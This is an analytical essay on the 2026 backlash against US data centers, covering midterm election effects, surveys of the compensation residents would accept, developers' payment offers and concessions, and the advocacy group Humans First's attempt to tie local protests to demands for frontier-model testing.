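CBS also reported that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. This would have happened even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose local data centers. In an August 2026 survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If the electorate contained equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, Democrats would receive 59% of the opponents' votes.

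In the CBS poll, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, and those who did still voted mostly for Republican candidates. In towns with a ballot measure on the issue, they could vote to restrict data centers and vote for a Republican on the same day.

The Massachusetts researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses, a more cautious claim than the headline. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) accepts that the issue was central to Democratic advertising but concludes that it probably didn't flip many votes. Neither analysis identifies how many Republicans changed their behavior, which requires comparing places that were more and less exposed to data centers.

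### The Humans First county analysis

Humans First, the conservative AI safety group that Kremer chairs, attempted that comparison. It combined election returns with data center records for 1,540 counties in 16 states and measured how much further counties with large data centers had moved toward Democrats than counties without them. Fox News obtained the group's memo and reported on it in *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box As GOP Strongholds Drift* (Scott, 2026) gives further figures. "Deep-red" counties are those Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024.

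| Counties with data centers or projects | Extra shift toward Democrats | Adjusted for other county differences? |
|---|---|---|
| All host counties | 2.2 points | No, but compared within states |
| Deep-red host counties | 2.1 points | No |
| Deep-red host counties | 0.75 points | Yes |
| Deep-red counties with only a proposed project | 1.1 points | Yes |
| Nine deep-red host counties on the group's bus tour | 2.2 points | Yes |

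Scott mistakenly gives 2.2 points as the effect in deep-red counties. The adjusted estimate for those counties is about a third of that.

The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. Host counties shifted further in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator. If data centers had no connection with voting, and each state were equally likely to lean either way, host counties would shift further in at least 14 of the 16 states about 0.2% of the time.

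Something other than data centers could still produce the same pattern in every state. Many host counties are on the edge of a growing metropolitan area and are gaining residents who vote differently from the farmers they replace. Humans First adjusted for past votes, recent voting trends, population size, race and ethnicity, and whether a county was urban or rural. This reduced the gap in deep-red host counties from 2.1 points to 0.75, so these differences accounted for nearly two-thirds of it. Fox News does not list education among the adjustments, although it has been one of the best predictors of how counties shift in recent elections. Adjusting for it might reduce the gap further.

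The 1.1-point gap in counties with only a proposed project could come from the fight over approval, when residents are angriest and have just learned about a secret agreement. Or the companies' latest sites may be in counties that were already changing. The gap can't be a response to living beside a data center, because a proposed one hasn't used any water or made any noise. Scott reports no margins of error, so the difference between 1.1 and 0.75 may be due to chance.

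It would be a mistake to credit the bus tour with the 2.2-point shift, because nine counties are very few and the group presumably scheduled its stops where it expected angry crowds. However, Humans First checked these counties for the same gap between 2020 and 2024 and found none, which makes a long-running local trend a less likely explanation there.

**Staying home or switching.** Republican vote totals fell by an additional 1.1% in deep-red host counties, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. This suggests that Republicans stayed home rather than switching parties. In a county with 700 Republican voters and 300 Democratic voters, for example, a 1.1% drop costs Republicans about 8 votes. If those 8 people stay home, the Republican margin shrinks by about half a point and the Democratic total doesn't change. If they vote for Democrats instead, the margin shrinks by 1.5 points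 and the Democratic total rises by 2.6%.

The adjusted gap of 0.75 points is closer to the first outcome, and a 2.6% rise in Democratic votes might have been large enough to notice. But a finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a few converts, who could be hidden in ordinary variation. According to the memo, county totals cannot separate Republicans who switched from those who abstained, and its findings are an association, which does not prove that data centers caused the shift.

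If abstention is the right explanation, it matters for coalition-building, because a Republican who skips an election is unhappy with the party's candidates but has not accepted the other party's program. Such a voter might be quite open to a Republican who opposes data centers.

The memo's author has an interest in its conclusion. Humans First wants Republican politicians to think they will lose their seats over data centers, and Kremer can press that argument from inside the party. The most dramatic of the memo's several comparisons are also the ones repeated most. These are reasons to prefer its adjusted estimates and to want someone else to repeat the work, but not to dismiss the analysis, since the election returns behind it are public.

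An effect confined to the counties that host data centers could decide a county commission seat or a very close legislative race, but rarely a statewide one. Humans First identified 114 proposed projects in 92 deep-red counties. If each county cast 20,000 votes, a 1.1-point change in the margin would be 220 votes per county, or about 20,000 in total. About 8 million Texans voted for governor in 2022, so a one-point margin there would be about 80,000 votes.

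The comparison could also miss a larger effect, because it measures only how host counties differ from others and would not show a loss that Republicans suffered everywhere. Higher power bills in the PJM region and television advertisements reach both kinds of county. If Republicans had lost two points over the issue in every Ohio county, the gap between host and non-host counties would be zero. The memo therefore cannot establish whether data centers helped decide the Ohio Senate race. Its narrower finding, that deep-red host counties shifted about a point further than similar places, is plausible but needs an independent check.

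### The industry's campaign

In November 2025, Build American AI, a nonprofit allied with the pro-industry political committee Leading the Future, began a $10 million national advertising campaign for a single federal AI policy. It later campaigned in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin as opposition to data centers grew.

The politicians closest to the industry did badly in Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio elected a governor who had promised a moratorium. In Wisconsin, Democrats won full control of the state government, and two Republican House members whom Newsweek rated as boosters lost their seats. These results don't show that the industry's advertising failed, because an industry group probably spends its money where it is already in trouble and could lose there even if its advertisements helped a little. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without the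 advertisements.

Money from the AI industry can hurt the candidates who take it. Graham, the senator who lost in South Carolina, had received $4.5 million from AI interests, among the largest sums of the cycle. Opponents could cite the donations as proof that he cared more about data centers than about his constituents' living costs. Republican candidates may weigh this when AI companies offer to help them against a local backlash.

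### Do the winners support rules on AI models?

The winners' best-known promises are about data center construction. A moratorium in Georgia, Ohio or Texas would stop or delay construction but would not require a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites a Washington Post analysis of campaign websites in which data centers made up by far the largest share of the AI policies candidates discussed.

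Newsweek's scores suggest that when voters replace a Republican with a Democrat because of a data center, they change Congress's views on data centers much more than its views on AI safety. Newsweek scored members from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. The scores are for the outgoing Congress, and the new members may differ.

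The Massachusetts researchers are more hopeful, arguing that public concern about data centers gives Democrats an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the new Congress's agenda. The incentive is real but does not favor any particular regulation. A member of Congress can satisfy voters who are angry about electricity bills by making data centers pay for their own power. Those voters have not asked for safety tests for frontier models, though a member who added the tests to the same legislation would probably lose few of their votes.

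The new governors take office in January 2027. Their budgets and first bills will be better evidence of their priorities than their campaign advertisements, particularly in Texas, where Hinojosa will have to decide how to carry out the pause. A governor who wanted to connect the two issues could exempt data centers whose owners accept outside testing of the models they train there. AI safety advocates would then get testing that the pause alone does not require, but many of the residents who voted for the pause would see the exemption as a loophole.

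## Can communities be paid to drop their opposition?

A developer can spend money to buy a landowner's farm, win a local government's vote, gain the consent of nearby residents, or cover enough of its own power costs that ratepayers elsewhere have no reason to care. Different people can refuse in each case. Developers usually get the land and often get the vote, but they have had much less success buying residents' consent.

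### Landowners and local governments

Land is the easiest thing to buy because a developer needs only enough willing sellers, not every landowner. The Kentucky family who turned down $26 million did not stop the project next door. Landowners who agree to sell also become allies. In Saline Township, Michigan, people who planned to sell their land joined the developer's lawsuit against the township, according to The Livingston Post's *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center* (2025).

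Saline shows what it can take to change a local government's vote. The township board rejected the rezoning by 4 to 1. Five weeks later, on October 15, 2025, the township and the developer, Related Digital, filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the settlement includes $8 million for fire services in the area, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects. The $14 million total is about $6,100 for each of the township's 2,277 residents, but none of it goes directly to households.

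Related Digital also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, agreed not to use water for cooling, and promised a fund for eventually dismantling the site. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported that the company must pay to fix neighbors' wells if its operations cause them to run dry. The township bargained for some of these terms. The company had offered $2 million for farmland and $5 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

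However, the lawsuit probably did more than the money to change the vote. "None of us up here wanted it. We still hate it," Trustee Dean Marion told residents at a meeting described in The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". One resident complained that lawyers had frightened the board with a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community, an outcome Lucas described as rare but possible. Even a 10% chance of losing $50 million is an expected cost of $5 million, or about $2,200 per resident, and a small township cannot spread that risk over many cases.

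The settlement did not buy the residents' consent either. At that meeting they told the board it should have fought instead of settling. Josh Lebaron, who lives 500 yards from the property, predicted that the company would break its water agreement and attacked the character of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which will use the site. Residents asked about a referendum, but Lucas explained that voters can overturn a rezoning but not a consent judgment.

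Saline Township residents were still objecting nine months later, when the board approved a tax abatement that the settlement required. Oracle, one of the companies behind the project, had wanted a 12-year, 50% abatement based on a valuation of $43 billion. The township used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, which made the tax break much smaller, and added a clawback that lets governments demand the money back if the project fails to meet conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The township gained from these terms, but its residents wanted the farmland to stay as it was.

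Some governments approve a project without a lawsuit. Supervisors in Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, voted 2 to 0 in September 2026 to approve a data center project within a planned 16-building complex, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). Some residents opposed the project, which came with a $14 million community benefits agreement. The case does not show that the $14 million won the supervisors' approval, because they may have voted yes for the expected tax revenue and treated the agreement as a bonus.

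Officials seem somewhat easier to persuade than their constituents. In a University of Michigan survey of the state's local officials, 74% said most of their residents would oppose a large data center, while 65% said most of their board or council would, according to CLOSUP's *Board/council support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*. The difference was larger in cities, where 17% of officials expected most of the council to be supportive but only 5% expected most residents to be. A developer who wins over the council but leaves residents angry takes a risk, because voters can replace the council, as they did in Festus, Missouri.

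### What residents say they would accept

Two surveys in 2026 asked Americans how much money it would take for them to accept a local data center. In June, the UVA National Security Institute asked 2,642 adults who either opposed a data center in their area or had no opinion to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all local residents. They were then asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to be willing to say they supported the project.

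The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would need more than $1 million. The median rose with household income, from $10,000 for people with incomes below $75,000 to $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that.

The researchers calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. That is 1.5% of the budget for a $16 billion project, and a year's delay could easily cost the developer more. The same payment would be 6 to 10% of the budget for a typical 250 MW data center, which costs $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion to build, so the idea suits the largest campuses best.

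A $10,000 payment would still leave many opponents, because half of the people asked wanted at least that much and many wanted far more. Non-supporters made up about 82% of the full sample. If half of them changed their minds and nobody else did, support would rise from about 18% to 59%, enough to win a referendum if people voted as they had answered. The remaining 41% could more than fill a hearing room, and would include disproportionately many wealthier residents, who can more easily pay for a lawyer. Because the rebate goes to everyone, the company can't pay only the holdouts more. Raising it to $50,000 for the whole county would cost $1.2 billion, or 7.5% of the $16 billion project.

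Heatmap's poll is much less encouraging for developers. In October, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. A majority chose the option that no amount was enough, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who would accept a payment, the median amount was around $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because many people entered $999,999, the most the survey allowed.

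The difference between the samples makes this gap harder to explain. The Virginia survey included only people who did not support a local data center, while Heatmap's sample also included supporters, who should be cheaper to satisfy. Registered voters tend to be older and better off than adults in general, so they may ask for more, but this is unlikely to turn a minority who refuse into a majority.

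The wording probably matters more. People who wanted over $1 million could say so in the Virginia survey, but in Heatmap's they had to enter a lower number or say that no amount was enough. If they all said no amount was enough, that alone could produce refusals from about a fifth of non-supporters. The Virginia survey also asked "under what conditions" people would support the project, which presumes that such conditions exist, while Heatmap's offered a way to reject the whole idea. Choosing that answer in a survey has no consequences, and it may appeal to people who are angry at the industry but would hesitate to turn down a real check.

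The payments also differed in form. A tax rebate that the local government negotiates for everyone resembles ordinary public policy, while cash for accepting a data center near one's home sounds more like a private bargain. People who would welcome a lower tax bill may be ashamed to take money for their consent. Opinion could also have hardened between June and October as the election campaign made data centers more controversial.

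The two surveys may have found about the same price. The Virginia survey's summary does not specify whether its median includes people who said that nothing could buy their support. If it excludes them, the median in both surveys was about $10,000 among people willing to name a sum, and the results differ only in how many people were willing. A pollster could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning people to questions about a rebate or a cash payment, with and without the option to refuse any amount.

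### Hazle Township and De Soto

NorthPoint Development has offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, almost exactly the median price. It wants to build Project Hazelnut, a data center complex linked to Amazon, on more than 1,200 acres of cleared forest. In June 2026 it proposed a $165 million community benefits package, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (2026). The package would include a new police station, lower trash fees, and $10,000 for each of 4,500 households once the first building is in service.

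Ed Negra, a retiree who had received four letters about the payment, told AFP that he calls it a bribe (eNCA, *'I call it a bribe'*, 2026). Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher, agreed and called it "a drop in the bucket" compared with the value his home could lose. For a homeowner who thinks this way, the payment is too small. A $10,000 payment covers a 4% fall in the value of a $250,000 house, so a person who expects a larger fall would expect to lose money by accepting, even if that expectation later proves wrong.

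NorthPoint's offer is also less generous than it looks next to the rebate described in the Virginia survey, because NorthPoint would pay each household, while the rebate would go to every resident. The township has 10,460 residents, so $45 million in checks comes to about $4,300 per person.

The case is weaker evidence against payments than the headlines suggest. Negra and Fasnacht live in a gated community with two golf courses, while one in six residents of the township lives below the poverty line. Fasnacht acknowledged that $10,000 would be a lot of money for a struggling young couple. Residents have won a township moratorium and a court order halting construction, so the offer has not ended the opposition, but they have not voted on the payment itself. *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built* (Herzlich, 2026) reports that most residents are still pushing back,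 and that some fear the project will speed up AI and eliminate jobs, a concern the payment does not address.

Any payment also has to be limited to some area, and people just outside it can still oppose the project. In Sugarloaf Township, across the valley from Hazle, residents are fighting a high-voltage line that would probably supply NorthPoint's data center. They would not receive the $10,000, although one of them, Erika Cook, may lose part of her land to a transmission tower through eminent domain.

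CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026) reports that the developer Digital Realty has offered each household in De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 a year for 10 years, as credits on utility bills and property taxes instead of a check. Because the payments are spread over a decade, the $10,000 total is worth about $7,700 today at a 5% discount rate.

The credits would cost $20 million in total, or 0.27% of the $7.5 billion campus. The company would also get back 80% of the new property tax its development generates, as reimbursement for eligible project costs, according to The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026). A household that learned of both terms might reasonably ask why the company needs so much of its tax back if it can afford to give money away. But the city expects $6 million a year in sales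 tax on the campus's electricity, three times the annual cost of the credits.

De Soto is a more favorable place for such an offer than Hazle. The campus would be next to a Panasonic battery plant, in a redevelopment district on a former army ammunition plant, and companies are already building other data centers in the city. Residents are not being asked to give up a forest they thought was permanent. Ledonne (2026) reported in *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households* that neighbors were nonetheless unsure about the offer. The city council has not rejected the project, but on November 19 it postponed its decision because it wanted more time to read a 150-page document. If De Soto accepts, it will be a useful example of an approval accompanied by a payment, though it won't prove that the payment was the reason.

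### The data center dividend

Supporters of a data center dividend want such payments to become normal policy. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, was one of the first organizations to promote the idea. Its head of research, Sam Lyman, argued in Fox News' *Can 'Data Center Dividends' Help Rural Americans Cash In* that Silicon Valley developers should not be the only people to get rich from AI. He also made his argument in a Heatmap interview, *The Case for a Data Center Dividend*, on September 18, 2026.

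President Trump soon began raising the idea in speeches and online. On October 21 he posted that companies wanting to make data centers popular should "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'". NorthPoint and Digital Realty had announced their offers before that post.

The model for such payments is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil and mineral income and pays residents each year. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska owns the oil and can demand a royalty from any company that extracts it, whereas a county does not own the computing done in a data center. The county would have to impose a tax or negotiate a contract, and a company that disliked the terms could try another county.

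An annual dividend could change local politics more than a single check. A household that receives $1,000 every year loses money if the data center closes, while one that has already spent a single $10,000 payment has no further stake in its success. If the dividend depends on the owner's profits, the household also has a reason to oppose regulation that would reduce those profits. A successful dividend could therefore turn some opponents of data centers into defenders of the AI industry, which would be worse for a coalition with AI safety advocates than if those opponents just stopped attending hearings.

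Heatmap concluded after the midterms that the dividend "appears to have backfired", but the election can't establish this, because Trump's post appeared only 13 days before the vote, hardly anyone had received a payment, and Republicans were losing for many other reasons. Heatmap's poll can't measure the reaction to the post either, because it took place in early to mid-October, before the post appeared. The poll does suggest that few people were already inclined to favor the idea.

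Adhum Carter Wolde-Lule, a director of the company Prism Power, still thinks that "the honest offer is money". In *America's data center industry doesn't have a communications problem*, Wolde-Lule (2026) says the industry has a credibility problem instead. Credibility also matters for payments, because Hazle's residents would get their checks only after the first building opened, when they could no longer stop it.

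### Why an offer can reduce support

Motivation crowding-out is the theory that paying people to accept something can weaken the reasons they already had for accepting it. For example, someone who would give blood out of duty may refuse to sell it. In standard economics, by contrast, offering more money makes people more willing to accept or, at worst, has no effect. Under the crowding-out theory, a payment raises support only if it attracts more people than it puts off.

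The best-known evidence comes from *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. In 1993 they interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. When they asked whether residents would accept the repository, 50.8% said yes. They then repeated the question with a yearly payment to every resident of the host community of $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person, varying the amount between respondents. Acceptance fell to 24.6%.

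The economists considered two other explanations. Residents might have been holding out for more money, but when interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. Residents might also have concluded from the payment that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought, but few saw a connection between the size of the payment and the risk. The remaining explanation was that many had accepted the repository as a civic duty, and payment made it a transaction. In six other communities that were candidates for a different repository, support fell less, from 41% to 27.4%.

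Related research is mixed on how often offering money makes people less willing. In Nevada, Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling (1990) found that tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did little to increase support for a nuclear waste site, but did not reduce it. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested the blood donation example in Sweden. When they offered about $7, the share of women willing to become donors fell from 52% to 30%, but men showed no significant change. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of rewards for giving blood and found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased donations. The Swiss reversal is therefore a real possibility but not a general rule, and none of these studies repeated its exact design.

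Crowding out probably applies only weakly to data centers. A payment can drive away only people who would have accepted the project without it, and in the Virginia survey that was fewer than one in five respondents. Even if it drove away all of them, support would fall by less than 20 points, compared with 26 in Wolfenschiessen. Civic duty is also a weaker motive for accepting a data center. Switzerland had already produced its waste and had to store it somewhere, but an American county has no comparable obligation to a company that could build elsewhere.

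Hazle may illustrate the explanation that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee rejected in the Swiss case. Negra thought the offer "works the opposite way", because people who suspect a bribe start to ask what is wrong with the project. This reaction requires no sense of duty, only distrust of the developer, which the university's comparison of data centers with warehouses found to be common.

Compensation might arouse less suspicion if it takes the form of a shared benefit. Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002) that people often prefer public goods to cash as compensation for an unwanted facility. A fire truck looks less like a bribe than a check does, and it also serves people who opposed the project. Community benefits agreements have this advantage, although residents of Saline received this kind of compensation and stayed angry.

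### Concessions on power and water

A company can also try to fix the problem people are complaining about instead of paying them to tolerate it. Microsoft pledged in early 2026 to pay more for the electricity its data centers use (Heatmap, *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*), and OpenAI has made a similar promise. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have announced ways to use less water (Bove 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*).

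A special tariff, which sets separate electricity prices and terms for very large customers, is binding, while a pledge depends on the company's willingness to keep it. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. A large new data center there must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 250 MW and uses only 100 MW would pay for at least 212.5 MW, so households don't have to cover the cost of lines built for power the company doesn't use.

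Such a tariff also discourages speculative requests, which fell by more than half at AEP Ohio after its tariff took effect. That could lower PJM's demand forecasts and therefore its capacity costs, but a state tariff on its own does not stop real data centers from raising the price everyone pays in PJM's auction. Federal law may eventually help, as the Senate has passed a permitting bill with a ratepayer protection provision.

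The table shows what each concession could accomplish if a company carried it out fully.

| Concession | Complaint it could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Special tariff | Households pay for a data center's lines and plants | Higher capacity prices in PJM |
| Closed-loop cooling | Heavy water use | Greater electricity use |
| Buildings far from the property line | Most of the noise | Lost farmland and new power lines |
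| No tax abatement | Public subsidies | Few permanent jobs |
| Published terms before any vote | Secrecy | All of the physical effects |

Polls suggest that the first two rows would matter to many opponents. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey that offered three possible reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). Those shares add up to 177%, so at least 38% of opponents chose more than one reason. If companies completely solved the power and water problems, at least the 41% who chose noise would still have a reason to object. In ARI's July survey, 77% were concerned about deals made without public input, the same share as for higher bills. Better cooling systems would not address that concern about public input, and private letters to households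 may make it worse.

Some concessions create new objections. Global Strategy Group's *Climate Power GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), written for a group that promotes clean energy, describes voters as receptive to local data centers that run on wind and solar power. But Cass County, Nebraska, refused a large solar farm before it paused data centers, so a campus with its own solar panels might face opposition there to both the panels and the data center. Jon Green, a county supervisor in Iowa, doubted that developers could afford such a condition. In Saline, one resident worried that the ban on evaporative cooling would make the data center use more electricity.

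Concessions do even less to win over people who object to the AI industry itself. In Milltown's survey, 59% of voters were unhappy that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. A dividend would satisfy some of them, but a tariff would not. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that people without a data center nearby see data centers as the embodiment of AI and think blocking construction is the way to stop the technology. If Vila is right, cheaper power and quieter fans will not change their minds.

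The tariff may matter most for a wider coalition, because higher bills are the main complaint residents would still have if a project moved to another county on the same grid. A company that paid all of its power costs would remove that complaint for millions of households, including many that no developer would offer money.

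## Who has tried to turn local anger into support for AI safety?

In 2026 an advocacy group called Humans First, the governor of Florida and two members of Congress each tried to connect data centers with rules on AI itself. Concessions on power, water and noise could settle many residents' complaints without changing the AI a company trains. People can also attend a rally or support a data center law without wanting any rule on AI models, so a better test of success than the rallies and bills themselves is whether local opponents took up a demand about the models, such as government testing before release.

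### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, covered technology for *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen worries most about transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to escape human limits, and thinks it should alarm Christians in particular. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

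That year Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches AI risks and has a lobbying arm. Allen says they began discussing a new group in the summer. He was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. One of the group's organizers told NBC News for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS also lent the group money, which it was to repay from donations.

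Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing, and Amy Kremer led the right. Kremer had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. CAIS staff had asked around for someone to lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her.

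The group did not focus mainly on data centers at first. It held at least nine town halls in March, four of them in Florida, and asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their large investors, according to the newsletter Spitfire News. Between 50 and 75 people came to a town hall in a Manhattan church, including engineers at AI companies and neighbors who wondered about their electricity bills. Half an hour into that meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay on X that attacked the group. The post drew more than 21 million views.

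A month later, Humans First relaunched as a conservative group with Kremer as its chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer gave the practical reason that the left and right use different words and organize differently. In Transformer's view, criticism from people close to Trump also played a significant part. The two explanations are compatible, since a group hoping to persuade a president who distrusts friends of the Democrats had good reason to drop its own Democrats. The group also lost Allen, who left over the split, and McCoy, who left after helping to turn the left wing into a separate organization.

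### The letter about AI models

In mid-May, Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. They compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that AI could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. This was an AI safety demand, and it went further than the administration would, because even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

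WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists signers who worked for AI safety groups, including Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The letter shows that a safety group can recruit pastors and Trump loyalists to support a strict rule on frontier models, but it offers little evidence about people fighting a rezoning.

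Some of the same people had already joined a broader effort. In January the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and labor leaders to New Orleans, and on March 4 it released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Endorsers of its five guidelines ranged from Bannon to Ralph Nader. This was also an agreement among national figures, whom the Future of Life Institute had invited because they already had followings.

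The letter's signers did not get what they wanted. Within days Trump postponed an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him against it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily share new models for up to 30 days (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Scientific American, 2026). The president of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but objected that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

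The letter probably deserves little credit even for the June order. Officials had been negotiating the earlier version for weeks, mainly because Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

Republican voters appear to agree with the signers. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Kahn cites, 79% of them favored government testing of AI models before release, and 87% favored a power to block models that threaten national security. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and people readily approve of safety tests when a pollster proposes them. The public also ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

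Humans First was therefore making a demand that many Republicans would accept, but few were angry about the issue behind it. In June, Kremer said data centers were angering conservatives more than any other issue.

### The July 18 protests

Kremer announced a national day of protest against data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. The group had 13 protest locations at the time. By July 18 it had 142 across 42 states, including 18 in Texas and 11 in Georgia, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026).

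The reference to dangerous AI systems had mostly disappeared by the time of the protests. According to Axios, the rallies' website listed seven dangers. Six were familiar local complaints, such as noise and secrecy, and the other was national security. At the protests, organizers demanded transparency, protection of resources and health, community benefits such as union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. Reuters reported no demand about AI models.

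Humans First hoped to connect local anger about data centers to the risks of AI, as a preview version of its protest site, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, shows. The site lists seven risks, beginning with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk, and describes them as coming from systems in training "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". This gives residents who resent a data center a reason to resent the AI trained there too. But the site calls for transparency, a fair deal and protection of community resources, all of which a county could win without gaining any influence over the AI, and it explicitly rejects a national moratorium.

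Nobody published a national count of protesters, but local organizers told Reuters that turnout was lower than expected in Atlanta and some rural areas. About a dozen people came in Atlanta, a dozen in Tyler, Texas, 50 in California's Imperial County, and 30 to 40 in Kenilworth, New Jersey. If those four sites were typical, around 4,000 people protested that day, equal to 0.6% of the combined membership of local opposition groups on Facebook. Four sites are too few for a reliable estimate, but crowds elsewhere would have to have been much larger for this to be a mass movement.

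Eva Cardona, a 31-year-old first-time activist, organized the Tyler protest because she had been hearing about unregulated AI and wanted to do more than post on Facebook. She was worried about AI before she protested a data center, but far more people start by opposing a data center, and Humans First needs them to become worried about AI.

### What reached Kenilworth?

Kenilworth is a borough of about 8,000 people where the cloud company CoreWeave is building a $1.8 billion data center. A local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, ran the protest there, and Transformer and Spitfire News both sent reporters. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize it, had joined the national day of protest after seeing an advertisement on Facebook. She learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally only on the day of the protest, from a reporter. "My focus is on opposing the data center,"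 she said. Some progressives had emailed Spaziani beforehand with concerns about Humans First's politics, but the other protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know little about the group beyond its name.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Coefficient Giving had also given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. This connection, which Transformer discloses, gives it some reason to favor Humans First, which CAIS started. But its report that a protest leader had barely heard of Humans First is unflattering to the group. Spitfire News, which is critical of Humans First's politics, also found a protest that a local group had organized for local reasons.

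The protesters complained about bills, fumes, property values and a council that had ignored them, and wanted to recall its members. Some also disliked AI. Someone had chalked "NO AI" on the pavement, and 22-year-old Alyssa Magnifico, who lives about 200 feet from the construction, said she and her friends avoid generative AI entirely. But another protester, Wanda España, uses Microsoft's AI assistant at work. Neither reporter quoted anyone who wanted the government to test or approve models. Magnifico's objection to AI is useful to a coalition, but there is no sign that it came from Humans First.

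Humans First gave the Kenilworth protesters a date and some publicity, which was useful because, according to Spaziani, many traditional journalists ignore local groups' requests for coverage. In return, Humans First could add another site to its national total. Neither side had to adopt the other's policy. Kenilworth differs from the rural places where most new projects are planned. It is a suburb near New York City, and many of the protesters were left-leaning residents of the next town.

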